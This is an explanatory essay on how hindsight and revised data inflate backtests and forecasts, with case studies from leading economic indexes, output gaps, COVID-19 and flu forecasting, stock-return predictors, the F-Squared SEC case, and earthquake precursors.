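The composite leading index combines about ten series that tend to turn before the economy does, including new orders, building permits, share prices and the length of the working week. The US Commerce Department launched it in 1968, and the Conference Board, a business research organization, took it over in the mid-1990s. The publisher occasionally replaces components and then recalculates the index for all earlier years. The Conference Board added the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates in 1996, so today's figures for 1973 include a component that was not in the figures published in 1973.

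Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested how useful the index was to forecasters at the time. Earlier studies had used the latest version of the index, even in out-of-sample tests. Diebold and Rudebusch assembled the versions, or vintages, published from December 1968 onwards. The first covers January 1959 to October 1968, and each later one adds a month. They refitted their forecasting equations to each vintage in turn, up to 1988, and forecast industrial production, which is the output of factories, mines and utilities.

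The benchmark was an autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own past values. Forecasts using the recomputed index were substantially better than the benchmark's. According to the summary by Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, this improvement disappeared when the index was used as published, and in many cases the autoregression gave the best forecasts.

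Part of the difference comes from ordinary revisions to the components. *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index*, a 1991 book chapter, notes that the publisher also updates the weights afterwards and adds or drops components "to improve leading performance". The chapter uses a dataset of more than 70,000 figures, with every preliminary, revised and final estimate of the index since 1968. Croushore concludes from Diebold and Rudebusch's work that the index predicts past recessions well only because its makers built it to explain the past.

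### The case against curve-fitting

McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, reject that conclusion. Both worked at the Conference Board, so they were defending their employer's product but also knew how it was made. The list of indicators goes back to 1938 and has had six major revisions. In their account, most changes happened because a better series became available, an agency stopped publishing an old one, or a component deteriorated, as an index of raw material prices did before 1996. Other changes followed new research, but they say nobody ran formal exercises to improve the fit.

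They also concede that the 1996 list removed two false recession warnings from the historical record, and that they cannot rule out overfitting. The motive hardly matters for a backtest, because a forecaster in 1973 did not have the Conference Board's reasons for adding a component in 1996, even if those reasons were excellent.

Their tests are more informative than the history. They forecast growth in the coincident index, a monthly measure of current economic conditions based on employment, income, sales and industrial production. They used 36 equations that differed in how far ahead they forecast and how much past data they included. For each, they measured how much the leading index reduced the mean squared error of an autoregression. The table shows the average reductions, calculated from their results.

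| Components of the leading index | Forecast period | Reduction with revised data | Reduction with data available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published at each date | 1968–2002 | 34% | 8% |
| As published at each date | 1968–1988 | 37% | 8% |
| As published at each date | 1989–2002 | 20% | 10% |
| 1989 list throughout | 1989–1996 | 27% | 16% |
| 1996 list throughout | 1989–1996 | 21% | 17% |
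| 1989 list throughout | 1989–2002 | 14% | −2% |
| 1996 list throughout | 1989–2002 | 15% | 12% |

In the first three rows, the column for revised data uses the recomputed index. McGuckin and Ozyildirim emphasize that the index as published still helped, reducing the error in 33 of the 36 equations over the whole period. But in the first row, about three quarters of the gain in the conventional test came from hindsight.

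The last four rows help show whether the Conference Board chose the 1996 list to fit past data. If it had, the new list should have beaten the old one on revised data for 1989 to 1996. It did worse, with a reduction of 21 percent instead of 27. The two lists did about equally well in those years with the data available at the time, so the new list's advantage over the full period must come from 1996 onwards, when it was already in use. This is fairly good evidence that the 1996 redefinition was an improvement and not a fit to old data.

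However, this evidence covers only one redefinition, tested on about six years with a single recession. Diebold and Rudebusch's suspicion was about the earlier redefinitions, which McGuckin and Ozyildirim could not test in the same way because electronic archives of the separate components begin only in 1989. The largest gap in the table, 37 percent against 8 percent, comes from the period for which nobody can separate the effect of redefinition from the effect of revised data.

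McGuckin and Ozyildirim also reproduced Diebold and Rudebusch's negative result, even on data extended to 2002. They attribute the disagreement to the choice of equation and of the series to forecast. Diebold and Rudebusch predicted monthly levels and changes in industrial production, while McGuckin and Ozyildirim predicted growth in the coincident index over one to nine months, which they consider closer to how practitioners use the index.

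### Later data in the Conference Board's own tests

Heij and colleagues found two problems with this kind of equation when they criticized a 2007 article by the same two economists and Victor Zarnowitz. The 2003 tests have both problems.

The first problem is that the growth period can begin before the data end. One equation forecasts growth over nine months using data up to the eighth of those months. Heij and colleagues treat it as a forecast of the coming nine months, which means it uses eight months of future data. If we instead date the forecast to the end of the eighth month, it uses no future data, but most of the growth it "forecasts" has already happened. In 24 of the 36 equations in the 2003 paper, the growth period began before the data ended.

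The second problem is that these tests used some data that nobody had at the time. The leading index came from original vintages, but the equations used revised figures for past values of the coincident index. Diebold and Rudebusch had done the same with industrial production. McGuckin and Ozyildirim knew about this and argued that it made their test harder to pass, because the autoregression got revised data and the leading index only preliminary data.

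Heij and colleagues used data vintages from January 1989 to May 2009 to forecast growth over the next one, three and six months. When every input came from the original vintages, the leading index did not improve forecasts of the coincident index at any horizon. When only the leading indicators came from the original vintages and the rest of the data was revised, the results were close to those with fully revised data, in which the leading index did reasonably well at three and six months.

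They also repeated the forecasts with later and later vintages, to see how long after the forecast date the data had to be published for the index to beat the autoregression. For the coincident index, it was about five years.

For industrial production, the result was the opposite of Diebold and Rudebusch's for the earlier decades. With only the data available at the time, adding the leading index reduced the mean squared error by 10 to 15 percent compared with the autoregression, and the gains were statistically significant at all three horizons. A statistical summary of the same ten components, recalculated at each date, did slightly better, although it included the interest-rate gap from 1989, seven years before the Conference Board adopted it.

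The quality of first releases may explain why the index helped with one series and not the other. The correlation between the first and latest figures for monthly growth was 0.85 for industrial production but only 0.55 for the coincident index. Heij and colleagues also cite evidence that revisions to industrial production became smaller after 1989, which could be one reason the index did better than in Diebold and Rudebusch's test.

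Despite a gain of 10 to 15 percent in average accuracy, the index does not reliably warn of recessions. When Heij and colleagues turned their growth forecasts for the coincident index into recession probabilities, all the methods they tried missed the 2001 recession and the early stage of the one that began around the start of 2008.

### Output gaps

With the leading index, the tests before 1989 could not separate revised data from redefinition. Orphanides and van Norden managed a similar separation for the output gap, the distance between an economy's output and its trend. They computed the American gap for 1966 to 1997 in three ways:

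1. The real-time estimate fits the trend to each quarter's original vintage and keeps only the latest value.
2. The "quasi-real" estimate takes the data published in 2000, but cuts them off at each quarter before fitting the trend.
3. The final estimate fits the trend once to all the data published in 2000.

The first two estimates use the same quarters, so any difference between them comes from data revisions. The second and third use the same revised figures, so any difference comes from the later quarters, which change the fitted trend. In backtesting terms, the quasi-real estimate is a simulated out-of-sample test with revised data, and the real-time estimate is the same test with original vintages.

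The table shows the typical size of each difference, as a percentage of output, for four ways of estimating the trend. The revisions are root mean squares, so the two parts do not add up to the total.

| Trend | Standard deviation of final gap | Total revision | Due to later quarters | Due to revised data | Quarters in which the real-time gap had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 4.34 | 1.44 | 49% |
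| Straight line with a bend in 1973 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 2.72 | 2.91 | 2.63 | 1.06 | 35% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 1.65 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 0.66 | 41% |

The straight-line trend shows how data from later quarters change the estimate for an earlier one. American growth slowed after 1973. In 1975, a line fitted to output since the war still rose at close to the old rate, and output appeared to be far below it. Adding the next two decades of slower growth made the line less steep. On the final estimate, output at the bottom of the 1975 recession was roughly on trend.

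The Hodrick–Prescott filter fits a smooth curve to the data. In the middle of a series, data on both sides constrain the curve, but at the end there are data on only one side. Porcellotti (2024) describes the filter as the one economists have criticized most for performing poorly at the end of a sample. It was also unreliable around business cycle peaks, where its real-time estimates were too low by 2.4 percent of output on average.

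For most of the eight methods tested, refitting the trend at each date removes most of the hindsight, even without the original data vintages. One exception is a model that also uses inflation to estimate the output gap. Revised data alone typically moved that model's estimate by 2.05 percent of output, almost as much as the total revision of 2.17 percent, and its estimated parameters were unstable.

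Central banks use the output gap to judge whether inflation is likely to rise. In a later paper, *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many final estimates of the gap appear quite useful for predicting inflation, but real-time estimates from the same methods predict it much less well. Croushore summarizes earlier work by Orphanides arguing that the Federal Reserve overreacted to poor estimates of the gap in the 1970s and kept monetary policy much too loose.

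### Epidemic forecasts

Epidemic data change within days, whereas economic revisions can take decades. Hospitals and laboratories report late, and when health departments clear a backlog, the cases appear as a sudden spike until someone assigns them to the right dates. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, give an example from Charlotte, North Carolina. For several weeks in autumn 2020, the published case rate ended in a spike. A correction on 19 October lowered the spike and changed earlier figures.

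Researchers tested whether five extra indicators improved forecasts of COVID-19 cases one to three weeks ahead in 306 American hospital regions. Three indicators came from medical insurance claims, one from an online survey and one from Google searches for loss of smell or taste. For each date from June to December 2020, they fitted their models to the data as it stood on that date, then repeated the process with finalized data.

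Finalized data made forecasts look up to 10 percent more accurate and changed which indicators looked useful. Two of the claims-based indicators both measure the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, using data from different companies. On finalized data, the two performed about equally well in case forecasts, and both clearly beat an autoregression. On the data first published, one was still among the best of the five indicators, but the other did no better than the autoregression because it was revised more heavily.

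McDonald and colleagues also replaced each indicator with random values drawn from its own history. These placebos gave essentially no improvement, so the gains from the real indicators probably did not come simply from adding another variable.

McDonald and colleagues treated the Google indicator less strictly, using its finalized values as if they had been available immediately. Google began publishing the indicator only in September 2020, and for the rest of that year it appeared at least a week late. It was the only indicator that improved forecasts on average while cases were rising, when a warning is most valuable, so that result should be tested with the delay included.

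Even a good team can easily make this mistake. In 2026, for example, Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a Google AI system that writes its own forecasting programs had beaten the official American ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions. The system's average error score for the 2024–25 season was 11 percent lower than the ensemble's (25.9 versus 29.1). However, the ensemble had made its forecasts live using the figures available at the time, while the AI system used finalized figures.

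Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed:

| Later revision of the latest figure | Share of forecasts | AI system's error relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
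| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The two were equally accurate where the figures barely changed, but the AI system's error was 31 percent lower where they changed most. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the reported advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that hindsight explains nearly all of the advantage.

The evidence is strong but does not fully establish that conclusion. The middle groups still show gains of 5 to 10 percent, which small revisions may or may not explain. Weeks with large revisions may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, since many fall around holidays. Grouping the revisions by number of admissions instead of percentage supports Bracher and Funk more clearly. In the 61 percent of cases where the revision was at most ten admissions, the system's error was only 2 percent lower. Rerunning the system on the original data would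 test this more directly than regrouping its old forecasts.

As Bracher and Funk say, none of this shows that the AI system forecasts badly. Matching the ensemble would be impressive in itself, and a revised version of the system ranked first for three diseases when it competed live the following season.

### Financial records that change without notice

Statistics offices announce their revisions, but companies that sell financial data may change old records without telling their customers. A researcher can then wrongly believe that a database shows what investors saw at the time.

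In *Rewriting History* (2009), Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston compared seven copies of a widely used database of analysts' share recommendations, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6 and 21.7 percent of the matching records differed from one copy to another. Some recommendations had changed, some records had appeared or vanished, and some had lost the analyst's name. The changes were not random, and they affected the measured profits of strategies that follow analysts' advice.

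In *Is History Repeating Itself?* (2021), Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found the same problem in ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Companies with higher scores had better share returns in one major provider's rewritten ratings, but not in the ratings as first issued. A backtest of an ESG strategy on the rewritten ratings would have shown a profit that an investor using the original ratings could not have earned.

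A researcher who has downloaded the data only once cannot tell whether past values have been changed. Researchers can guard against this by keeping dated copies or using a provider that records when each value entered the database.

### What archives hold and what they cannot restore

Data as first published have become much easier to get. Croushore began building a large American archive in the mid-1990s and put it online in 1999 with the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) offers vintages for its member countries from 1999, and the Bank of England's collection starts in 1990. For COVID-19, the database that McDonald and colleagues used has an "as of" setting that returns the data as they stood on a chosen day, as described in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*. Bracher and Funk report that software for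 fetching and freezing epidemic vintages is only beginning to appear, and that studies of past epidemics still regularly use finalized data.

Some indicators need an archive of past versions even if their inputs are never revised. The OECD recalculates its leading indicators every month, using a method that includes a Hodrick–Prescott filter. A new month of data can therefore shift an indicator's earlier turning points, just as later quarters change earlier estimates of the output gap.

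An archive has no vintages from before someone began saving them, and it does not always record the exact day that data came out. McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Zarnowitz (2003), in *A More Timely and Useful Index of Leading Indicators*, wanted to simulate an index published in the third week of each month. Seven of its ten components were available by then, but the archive did not store them until the following month, so the researchers took the values from the next vintage. An agency could have revised some of those values before they were archived.

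A rerun can also understate how well forecasters could have done, because a rule that treats every first release as final may do worse than a competent forecaster with the same data. People who work with preliminary figures learn how those figures tend to be revised. Croushore cites research showing that revisions to output in Japan and Britain were partly predictable at the time, and McDonald and colleagues expect that estimating the final values of the claims data would have improved their forecasts.

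Orphanides and van Norden faced a different gap in the record when they drew the trend with a bend in 1973. Their vintages contain what the government published about output in 1974, but not when economists became convinced that growth had slowed for good. They assumed that a forecaster would have added the bend from 1977, citing that year's report by the President's Council of Economic Advisers and the debate at the time. This trend had the smallest revisions of the four in the table, but that result depends partly on their choice of 1977, made more than twenty years later.

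## Results after publication or launch, and errors found on re-examination

Data vintages show what forecasters could see at the time, but they don't undo design choices made with knowledge of the outcome. Results from after an indicator's publication or launch are a better check on those choices, because nobody could have used them to design it. Most indicators do worse in these later years. Hindsight in the backtest is one possible reason. In financial markets, investors may also trade on a published indicator until the profit shrinks, and in any field the relationship between the indicator and the outcome may change.

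### Stock predictors before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 studies. Each predictor is a characteristic of a company, such as its size or its recent share returns, that the original study linked to later returns. Every month, for each predictor, McLean and Pontiff bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They used data up to 2013 and split each predictor's history where the original study's data ended and again when the study was published.

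| Period | Average length in months | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 323 | 0.582% | – |
| After those data, before publication | 56 | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor's later returns with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from the declines in the simple averages.

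The original returns fell by only 26 percent after the original data ended, whereas they should have vanished if they had come entirely from luck and selection. Part of that fall may have come from investors who had read the papers before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percent as an upper limit on what they call statistical bias. They attribute at least the other 32 points of the decline after publication to investors who learned from the research.

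These estimates are imprecise. In a 2013 draft covering 82 predictors, the two declines were only about 10 and 35 percent. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put the standard error of the 26 percent figure at about 10 percentage points, so the true share of bias could be anywhere from zero to 46 percent.

### Did investors trade the profits away?

Trading became much cheaper over these decades and hedge funds multiplied, which could have reduced the returns of every predictor, published or not. McLean and Pontiff accounted for this by comparing published and unpublished predictors within the same month, which was possible in most months because the studies came out in different years. Publication still lowered returns by 0.31 percentage points a month, or 53 percent of the original average, a drop that a change affecting all predictors equally cannot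 explain.

They also found signs that investors were trading on the predictors. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares that a predictor selected, and short sellers concentrated more on those it ranked as likely losers. Returns were higher for predictors that rely on shares that are expensive to trade or risky to bet on, as expected if those costs and risks keep traders from removing the whole profit. There is no obvious reason why hindsight in an old backtest would change how people trade years later, so the changes in trading are good evidence that investors caused part of the decline in returns.

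They also found that returns fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns. If a predictor's original return was 0.4 points above the average, its monthly return fell by an extra 0.21 points after its original data ended. This fits both explanations, because high returns attract traders but are also more likely to include good luck.

Chen and Zimmermann cite work showing that returns were also about half as large in the years before the original studies' data begin, mostly before 1963. Trading on published research cannot explain this. Chen and Zimmermann think markets were different then, with less of the uninformed trading and fewer of the small, illiquid shares that predictors may depend on. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if researchers had studied a favourable period, by chance or by choice, because returns would be weaker both before and after it.

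### Estimating luck from the t-statistics

Chen and Zimmermann have a more precise way to estimate the share of luck, which doesn't depend on later returns. They assembled 207 predictors from 140 papers and modelled each t-statistic as

*t = θ + Z*

where *θ* is the predictor's true average return divided by its standard error, and *Z* is luck, a random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that across all the ideas researchers try, *θ* is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The best estimate of a predictor's true value is then

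*estimate of θ = t × (1 − 1/(1 + σ²))*

For a predictor with a t-statistic of 4, the estimate is 2 if *σ* is 1 and 3.6 if *σ* is 3. The formula still holds if journals publish only predictors with t-statistics above 2, provided they select on the t-statistic alone.

Of the 207 published t-statistics, 121 exceed 3, 74 exceed 4 and 12 exceed 8, whereas most would be only a little above 2 if no predictor worked. A *σ* of about 3 fits this spread and implies that luck accounts for about 10 percent of the average published return. Chen and Zimmermann report that three research teams using different models estimated this share at 10 to 15 percent.

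They also argue that any part of the average return due to luck should disappear within months of the end of the original data, because the monthly returns of these predictors are almost unrelated from one month to the next. Returns instead fell gradually, by 25 percent over three years, 40 percent over five and 50 percent over ten. Chen and Zimmermann attribute about 12 percentage points of the 50 percent decline to selection and the other 38 to a real fall in returns.

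Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, conclude that most stock predictors are not flukes. They group the predictors into 13 themes and find that most still work in a new dataset covering 93 countries. According to Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable*, they count 82 percent of predictors as replicable, compared with 35 percent in more pessimistic work.

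Much of that gap depends on what counts as a replication. The 35 percent figure comes from Hou, Xue and Zhang, who tested 452 trading strategies in 2020. Chen and Zimmermann point out that the original papers had clearly shown statistically significant returns for only about 26 percent of those strategies, so many of the strategies counted as failures matched the original results. Foreign data help rule out luck in the American record, although Chen and Zimmermann note that returns outside the United States are only about half as large.

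### Predictors of the whole stock market

Predictors of the equity premium have a worse record. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) re-examined the 17 variables from Welch and Goyal's earlier study and 29 variables from 26 later papers, using data through 2021. More than a third of the 29 newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample. Half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample, so at most nine or ten of the 29 passed both tests.

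The in-sample failures are notable because the data still included the years researchers had used to discover each variable. If a variable has a t-statistic of 2.5 over 40 years and then no relationship with returns for 15 years, its t-statistic over all 55 years would typically be about 2.1, still above the usual threshold of 2. A variable that loses significance therefore probably had weaker evidence to begin with, or a relationship that later reversed.

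Chen and Zimmermann looked at an earlier draft of the study and counted 21 variables that had improved real-time forecasts in the original papers. Only 10 still did so in the replications. Six were significant at the 5 percent level and none at the 1 percent level. Some of the differences arose because the tests began in different years. Chen and Zimmermann consider the results consistent with a major problem of publication bias, but they want more evidence because both large re-examinations involve Goyal and Welch.

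One reason for the contrast with stock predictors is that equity-premium variables are tested on less data. A stock predictor is tested on hundreds or thousands of companies every month, so much of the luck cancels out. An equity-premium variable has only one outcome per period, so a few unusual years, such as those of the 1970s oil shock, can make a useless variable look good.

### Trading strategies after launch

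Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared backtests of 888 trading strategies with at least six months of later data for each. Users had written the strategies on Quantopian, a website for building and backtesting trading programs, and the researchers worked for the company. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance.

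That number is weaker evidence against the backtests than it seems. Over six months, luck alone gives a measured annual Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even someone who knew every true ratio could explain only 11 percent of the variation in six-month results. But noise is not the full explanation, because a machine-learning model that used many features of the backtests explained 17 percent of the variation in results among strategies it had not seen.

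The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for strategies whose authors had run more backtests, which is the effect that repeated search on the same data should have. This doesn't prove that the search caused the gap, because authors may also run more backtests on difficult or complicated strategies. Investors copying published research are an unlikely cause.

Investment banks sell rule-based strategies to clients, usually with a backtest. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, compared the backtests of 215 such strategies with their results after launch and found that the Sharpe ratio fell by a median of 73 percent. The decline was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. LeCompte's summary, *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives median Sharpe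 ratios of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, and reports that the strategies came from 15 banks and deteriorated in every asset class.

The backtests covered 10.7 years on average, according to the blog Mathematical Investor. Over that long, luck gives the Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the gap between 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 after launch is 2.9 standard deviations. A bank would have to try about 300 independent versions of each strategy for the best one to be that lucky on average. Real versions resemble one another, so it would have to try far more. Banks can easily run thousands of backtests, but this calculation suggests that something else may have contributed to the gap, perhaps a timing error in some backtests or worse markets after launch.

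The 73 percent decline for bank strategies is hard to compare with the 26 percent for academic predictors. Banks choose which strategies to launch partly by their backtests, and the bank study measures risk-adjusted performance rather than average returns. The bank strategies also had live results, whereas McLean and Pontiff calculated the later returns themselves, using the same kind of calculation as for the earlier ones.

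### Google Flu Trends

Performance also declines in fields where trading cannot erode the effect. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures after a delay of one to two weeks, so estimates from searches could give earlier warning of an outbreak.

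*Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data* (Ginsberg et al., 2009) compared 50 million common search terms with CDC flu data from 2003 to early 2007 and kept the 45 that together fitted best. Searches about high school basketball ranked in the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. On data from March 2007 to May 2008, which were not used to select the terms, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures.

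This test of Google Flu Trends was out-of-sample, so the selection of search terms could not have directly inflated the result. But it covered little more than one ordinary winter and could not show whether the terms tracked flu itself or the time of year. In spring 2009, a new strain of flu caused an outbreak outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends badly underestimated it. Google then changed the model.

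*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, found that Google Flu Trends, which had earlier underestimated flu, gave estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the 2012–13 season, its estimates reached more than double the CDC figure. The researchers also built a simple forecast from the time of year and the CDC's own delayed data. Its average error was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data did contain useful information.

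Google blamed the overestimates on heavy news coverage, which it said led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but object that the estimates had been too high for two years, not just during one alarming season. They suspect changes to the search engine. In 2011, Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu.

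"The Parable of Google Flu" criticizes how Google Flu Trends selected its search terms, since a search through 50 million terms for matches to 1,152 data points will find many that match by chance. The model's failure in 2009 supports this criticism, because that was the first outbreak that didn't follow the winter pattern. The errors after 2011 seem more likely to come from changes in searching, because they began nearly two years after Google had revised the model. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Google never published the 45 terms in the original model. It stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

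### Leaks that continue after publication

Returns can therefore decline after publication even when the backtest had no look-ahead bias. A leak in a published method can also prevent a decline by continuing to inflate the returns measured on later data, just as Gencay's planted leak kept inflating results in the test period.

The 26 percent in McLean and Pontiff's study is therefore an upper limit only on luck and selection, not on all forms of look-ahead bias. A faithful replication can also miss look-ahead bias, because repeating a method repeats any leak in it. Chen and Zimmermann found that their t-statistics matched the original ones on average, and concluded that authors' mistakes were small. The match shows that other researchers can obtain the same numbers, but not that an investor could have earned the returns.

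*Too Good to Be True*, a study by Duarte, Jones and colleagues, re-examined three influential papers on trading options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. One of the papers reported an average return of more than 3 percent a day. According to Rice Business' *When Research Promises the Impossible, Investors Pay the Price*, the strategy was supposed to choose contracts at the start of the day, but its filter used each contract's average price over the whole day.

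Filtering contracts by their average price for the day can create a false profit in a backtest, as an invented example shows. Two options both cost $1.00 in the morning. One rises steadily to $1.50 by the evening and the other falls steadily to $0.50, so someone who buys both makes nothing. To avoid unreliable prices, a researcher removes all contracts that averaged below $0.80 that day. This removes the falling option, which averaged $0.75, and keeps the rising one, which averaged $1.25. The backtest then shows a profit of 50 percent in one day. It would show a similar profit on any later day, so waiting for new data would not expose the error.

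Researchers who capped extreme corporate bond returns after the fact introduced the same kind of leak. One affected strategy is momentum, which buys bonds that have recently risen and bets against those that have fallen. It can lose heavily if a fallen bond rebounds, and capping large gains hides much of that loss. The table shows average monthly returns with and without the later information. The options figures come from LeCompte's *Look-ahead Bias in Option Trading Backtests*, which summarizes a 2023 draft by Duarte and colleagues. The bond figures come from Dickerson and colleagues.

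| Strategy | Period | With later information | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options chosen by the company's profitability | 2012–2020 | 2.27% | 0.10% |
| Call options, strategy based on supplying liquidity | 1996–2016 | 1.52% | 0.19% |
| Bond momentum over six months | 2002–2024 | 0.30% | 0.00% |
| Bond momentum over twelve months | 2002–2024 | above zero | −0.13% |

These comparisons are much better evidence of look-ahead bias than a decline is, because neither traders nor a changed market can explain the difference between the columns.

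Such comparisons take a lot of work, however. Duarte and colleagues had to try 190 procedures before they could work out how one paper's sample had been selected. They examined only three papers, all suspect because their returns looked implausibly high, so their results don't show how common the error is. Garcia-Ares and Muravyev find that options strategies still earn about 0.5 percent a month after the correction, and that the profits persist after publication.

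An indicator can have look-ahead bias and also become less predictive over time. Honarvar and Howard (2025), in *Better Opt Out*, studied signals that use options prices to predict share returns. The signals worked well from 1996 to 2008 and much less well afterwards. Honarvar and Howard also found look-ahead bias in the signals, because the data recorded options prices and share prices at different times of day. If the options price is recorded later, it can reflect news that the recorded share price does not yet include, and the signal then "predicts" a move that has already begun. The decline after 2008 therefore does not by itself show that investors had learned to use the signals.

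### F-Squared's mistimed backtest

In December 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, brought a case against F-Squared Investments that involved a timing error of this kind. The firm sold a strategy called AlphaSector, which moved money in and out of funds that each held the shares of one industry. F-Squared advertised a successful record going back to April 2001 and described the record as "not backtested". But nobody had used the strategy before the autumn of 2008, and all the earlier results came from a backtest.

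The backtest was also wrong because F-Squared had calculated the returns as if it could act on each signal a week before that was possible. The signals followed price trends, so they tended to change to "sell" after a fall and to "buy" after a rise. If a fund dropped from $50 to $46 in a week and the signal then changed to "sell", a real client would sell at $46, but the backtest would record a sale at $50.

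Small errors of this kind compound quickly. If the signal changed four times a year and each early trade gained 2 percent, the error would add about 8 percent a year, or nearly 80 percent over seven and a half years. The SEC found that the actual error inflated AlphaSector's results by about 350 percent. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $35 million.

The SEC's case was mainly about presenting hypothetical results as real ones, and an honest label would not have corrected the calculation. The false gains would have stopped at launch, because real trades cannot use next week's signal, but clients could not have distinguished this from bad luck or a less favourable market. Finding the cause required the dates of the signals and trades in the original calculation.

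## Prediction tests on events that had not yet happened

If F-Squared's clients had received each AlphaSector signal on its date, they could have checked the advertised returns themselves. A prediction test gives outsiders that kind of record. A complete one has five parts:

1. The forecaster freezes the rule, including its settings and data sources.
2. Each forecast has a date that outsiders can verify, and specifies what will happen, where and by when.
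3. The tester fixes the scoring method in advance, including how far off a forecast can be and still count as a hit.
4. The tester names a baseline to beat, such as random alarms or the long-run average.
5. The score includes every alarm and every missed event.

Forecasters often carefully record when they made a prediction but neglect to decide in advance how to score it. An honest advance prediction can then look successful because someone chose the scoring method after the event.

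### Electrical signals before Greek earthquakes

Since 1981, a group of physicists in Athens, known as VAN after its founders' initials, has reported electrical signals before earthquakes in Greece. The group issued predictions in advance, so the debate has mostly been about what counts as a successful prediction.

Mulargia and Gasperini, in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors* (1992), examined the 32 predictions that VAN issued from January 1987 to November 1989. They could score 29 of them. VAN's own publication used two limits for the error in location and two for the delay before the earthquake, which gives four ways to count:

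| Largest error in location | Longest delay | Correct predictions out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 11 days | 1 |
| 30 km | 22 days | 4 |
| 120 km | 11 days | 20 |
| 120 km | 22 days | 28 |

A supporter could report 28 successes and a critic only one. Even 28 is unimpressive, because the region had 547 earthquakes of suitable size during those 35 months, about one every two days. Mulargia and Gasperini also varied the area and the magnitude limits, again using the options in VAN's publication. The best result was two correct predictions out of four large earthquakes, which would happen by chance 17 percent of the time.

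The VAN group replied that this procedure would reject even a perfect method. One complaint was that it used different magnitude limits for earthquakes and predictions. In one version, Mulargia and Gasperini counted only earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more but kept predictions down to 5.1, so a correct prediction of a magnitude 5.2 earthquake would count as a false alarm. The objection to that version is fair, although Mulargia and Gasperini had taken the rule from one of VAN's own tables.

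The group also objected that the calculation treats earthquakes as independent, when aftershocks come in clusters. This is a weakness, but it doesn't seem to affect a simpler comparison that Mulargia and Gasperini had made earlier. They generated 24 imaginary predictions on random dates, all for magnitude 5.0 at the same central point in Greece. These did better than VAN's 24 predictions from nearly the same period.

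In *Precursor candidacy and validation* (1996), Mulargia and Gasperini proposed separating two steps. In the learning step, researchers search past data for a candidate precursor and set the rules for what counts as a hit. In the validation step, they apply those rules unchanged to independent data. They argued that the VAN signals had not properly passed even the learning step, because the group had never stated its rules clearly and its predictions could be read in several ways.

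### Radon alarms in Italy

After deadly earthquakes in 2009 and 2012, Italy's civil protection department funded nine groups to look for precursors. Only three produced testable results by the May 2013 deadline. *Purported precursors* (Mulargia, Gasperini and colleagues, 2015) evaluated those results.

One group had measured radon, a radioactive gas, in a well in north-eastern Italy since 2002. The researcher behind the proposal set the alarm threshold at 496 units up to 2009 and at 149 from 2010, without giving a reason. Mulargia and colleagues inferred that somebody had changed the threshold afterwards to improve the score. They instead used a single threshold for the whole period, two standard deviations above the mean. As they acknowledge, nobody could have known that threshold in advance either, so their test was still a backtest.

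For a baseline, they kept the number and lengths of the real alarms, shuffled their order and placed them at random over the test period without overlaps. They then counted how often the random alarms did at least as well as the real ones. This method uses the real earthquakes, clusters included, so it doesn't depend on a theory of when earthquakes happen.

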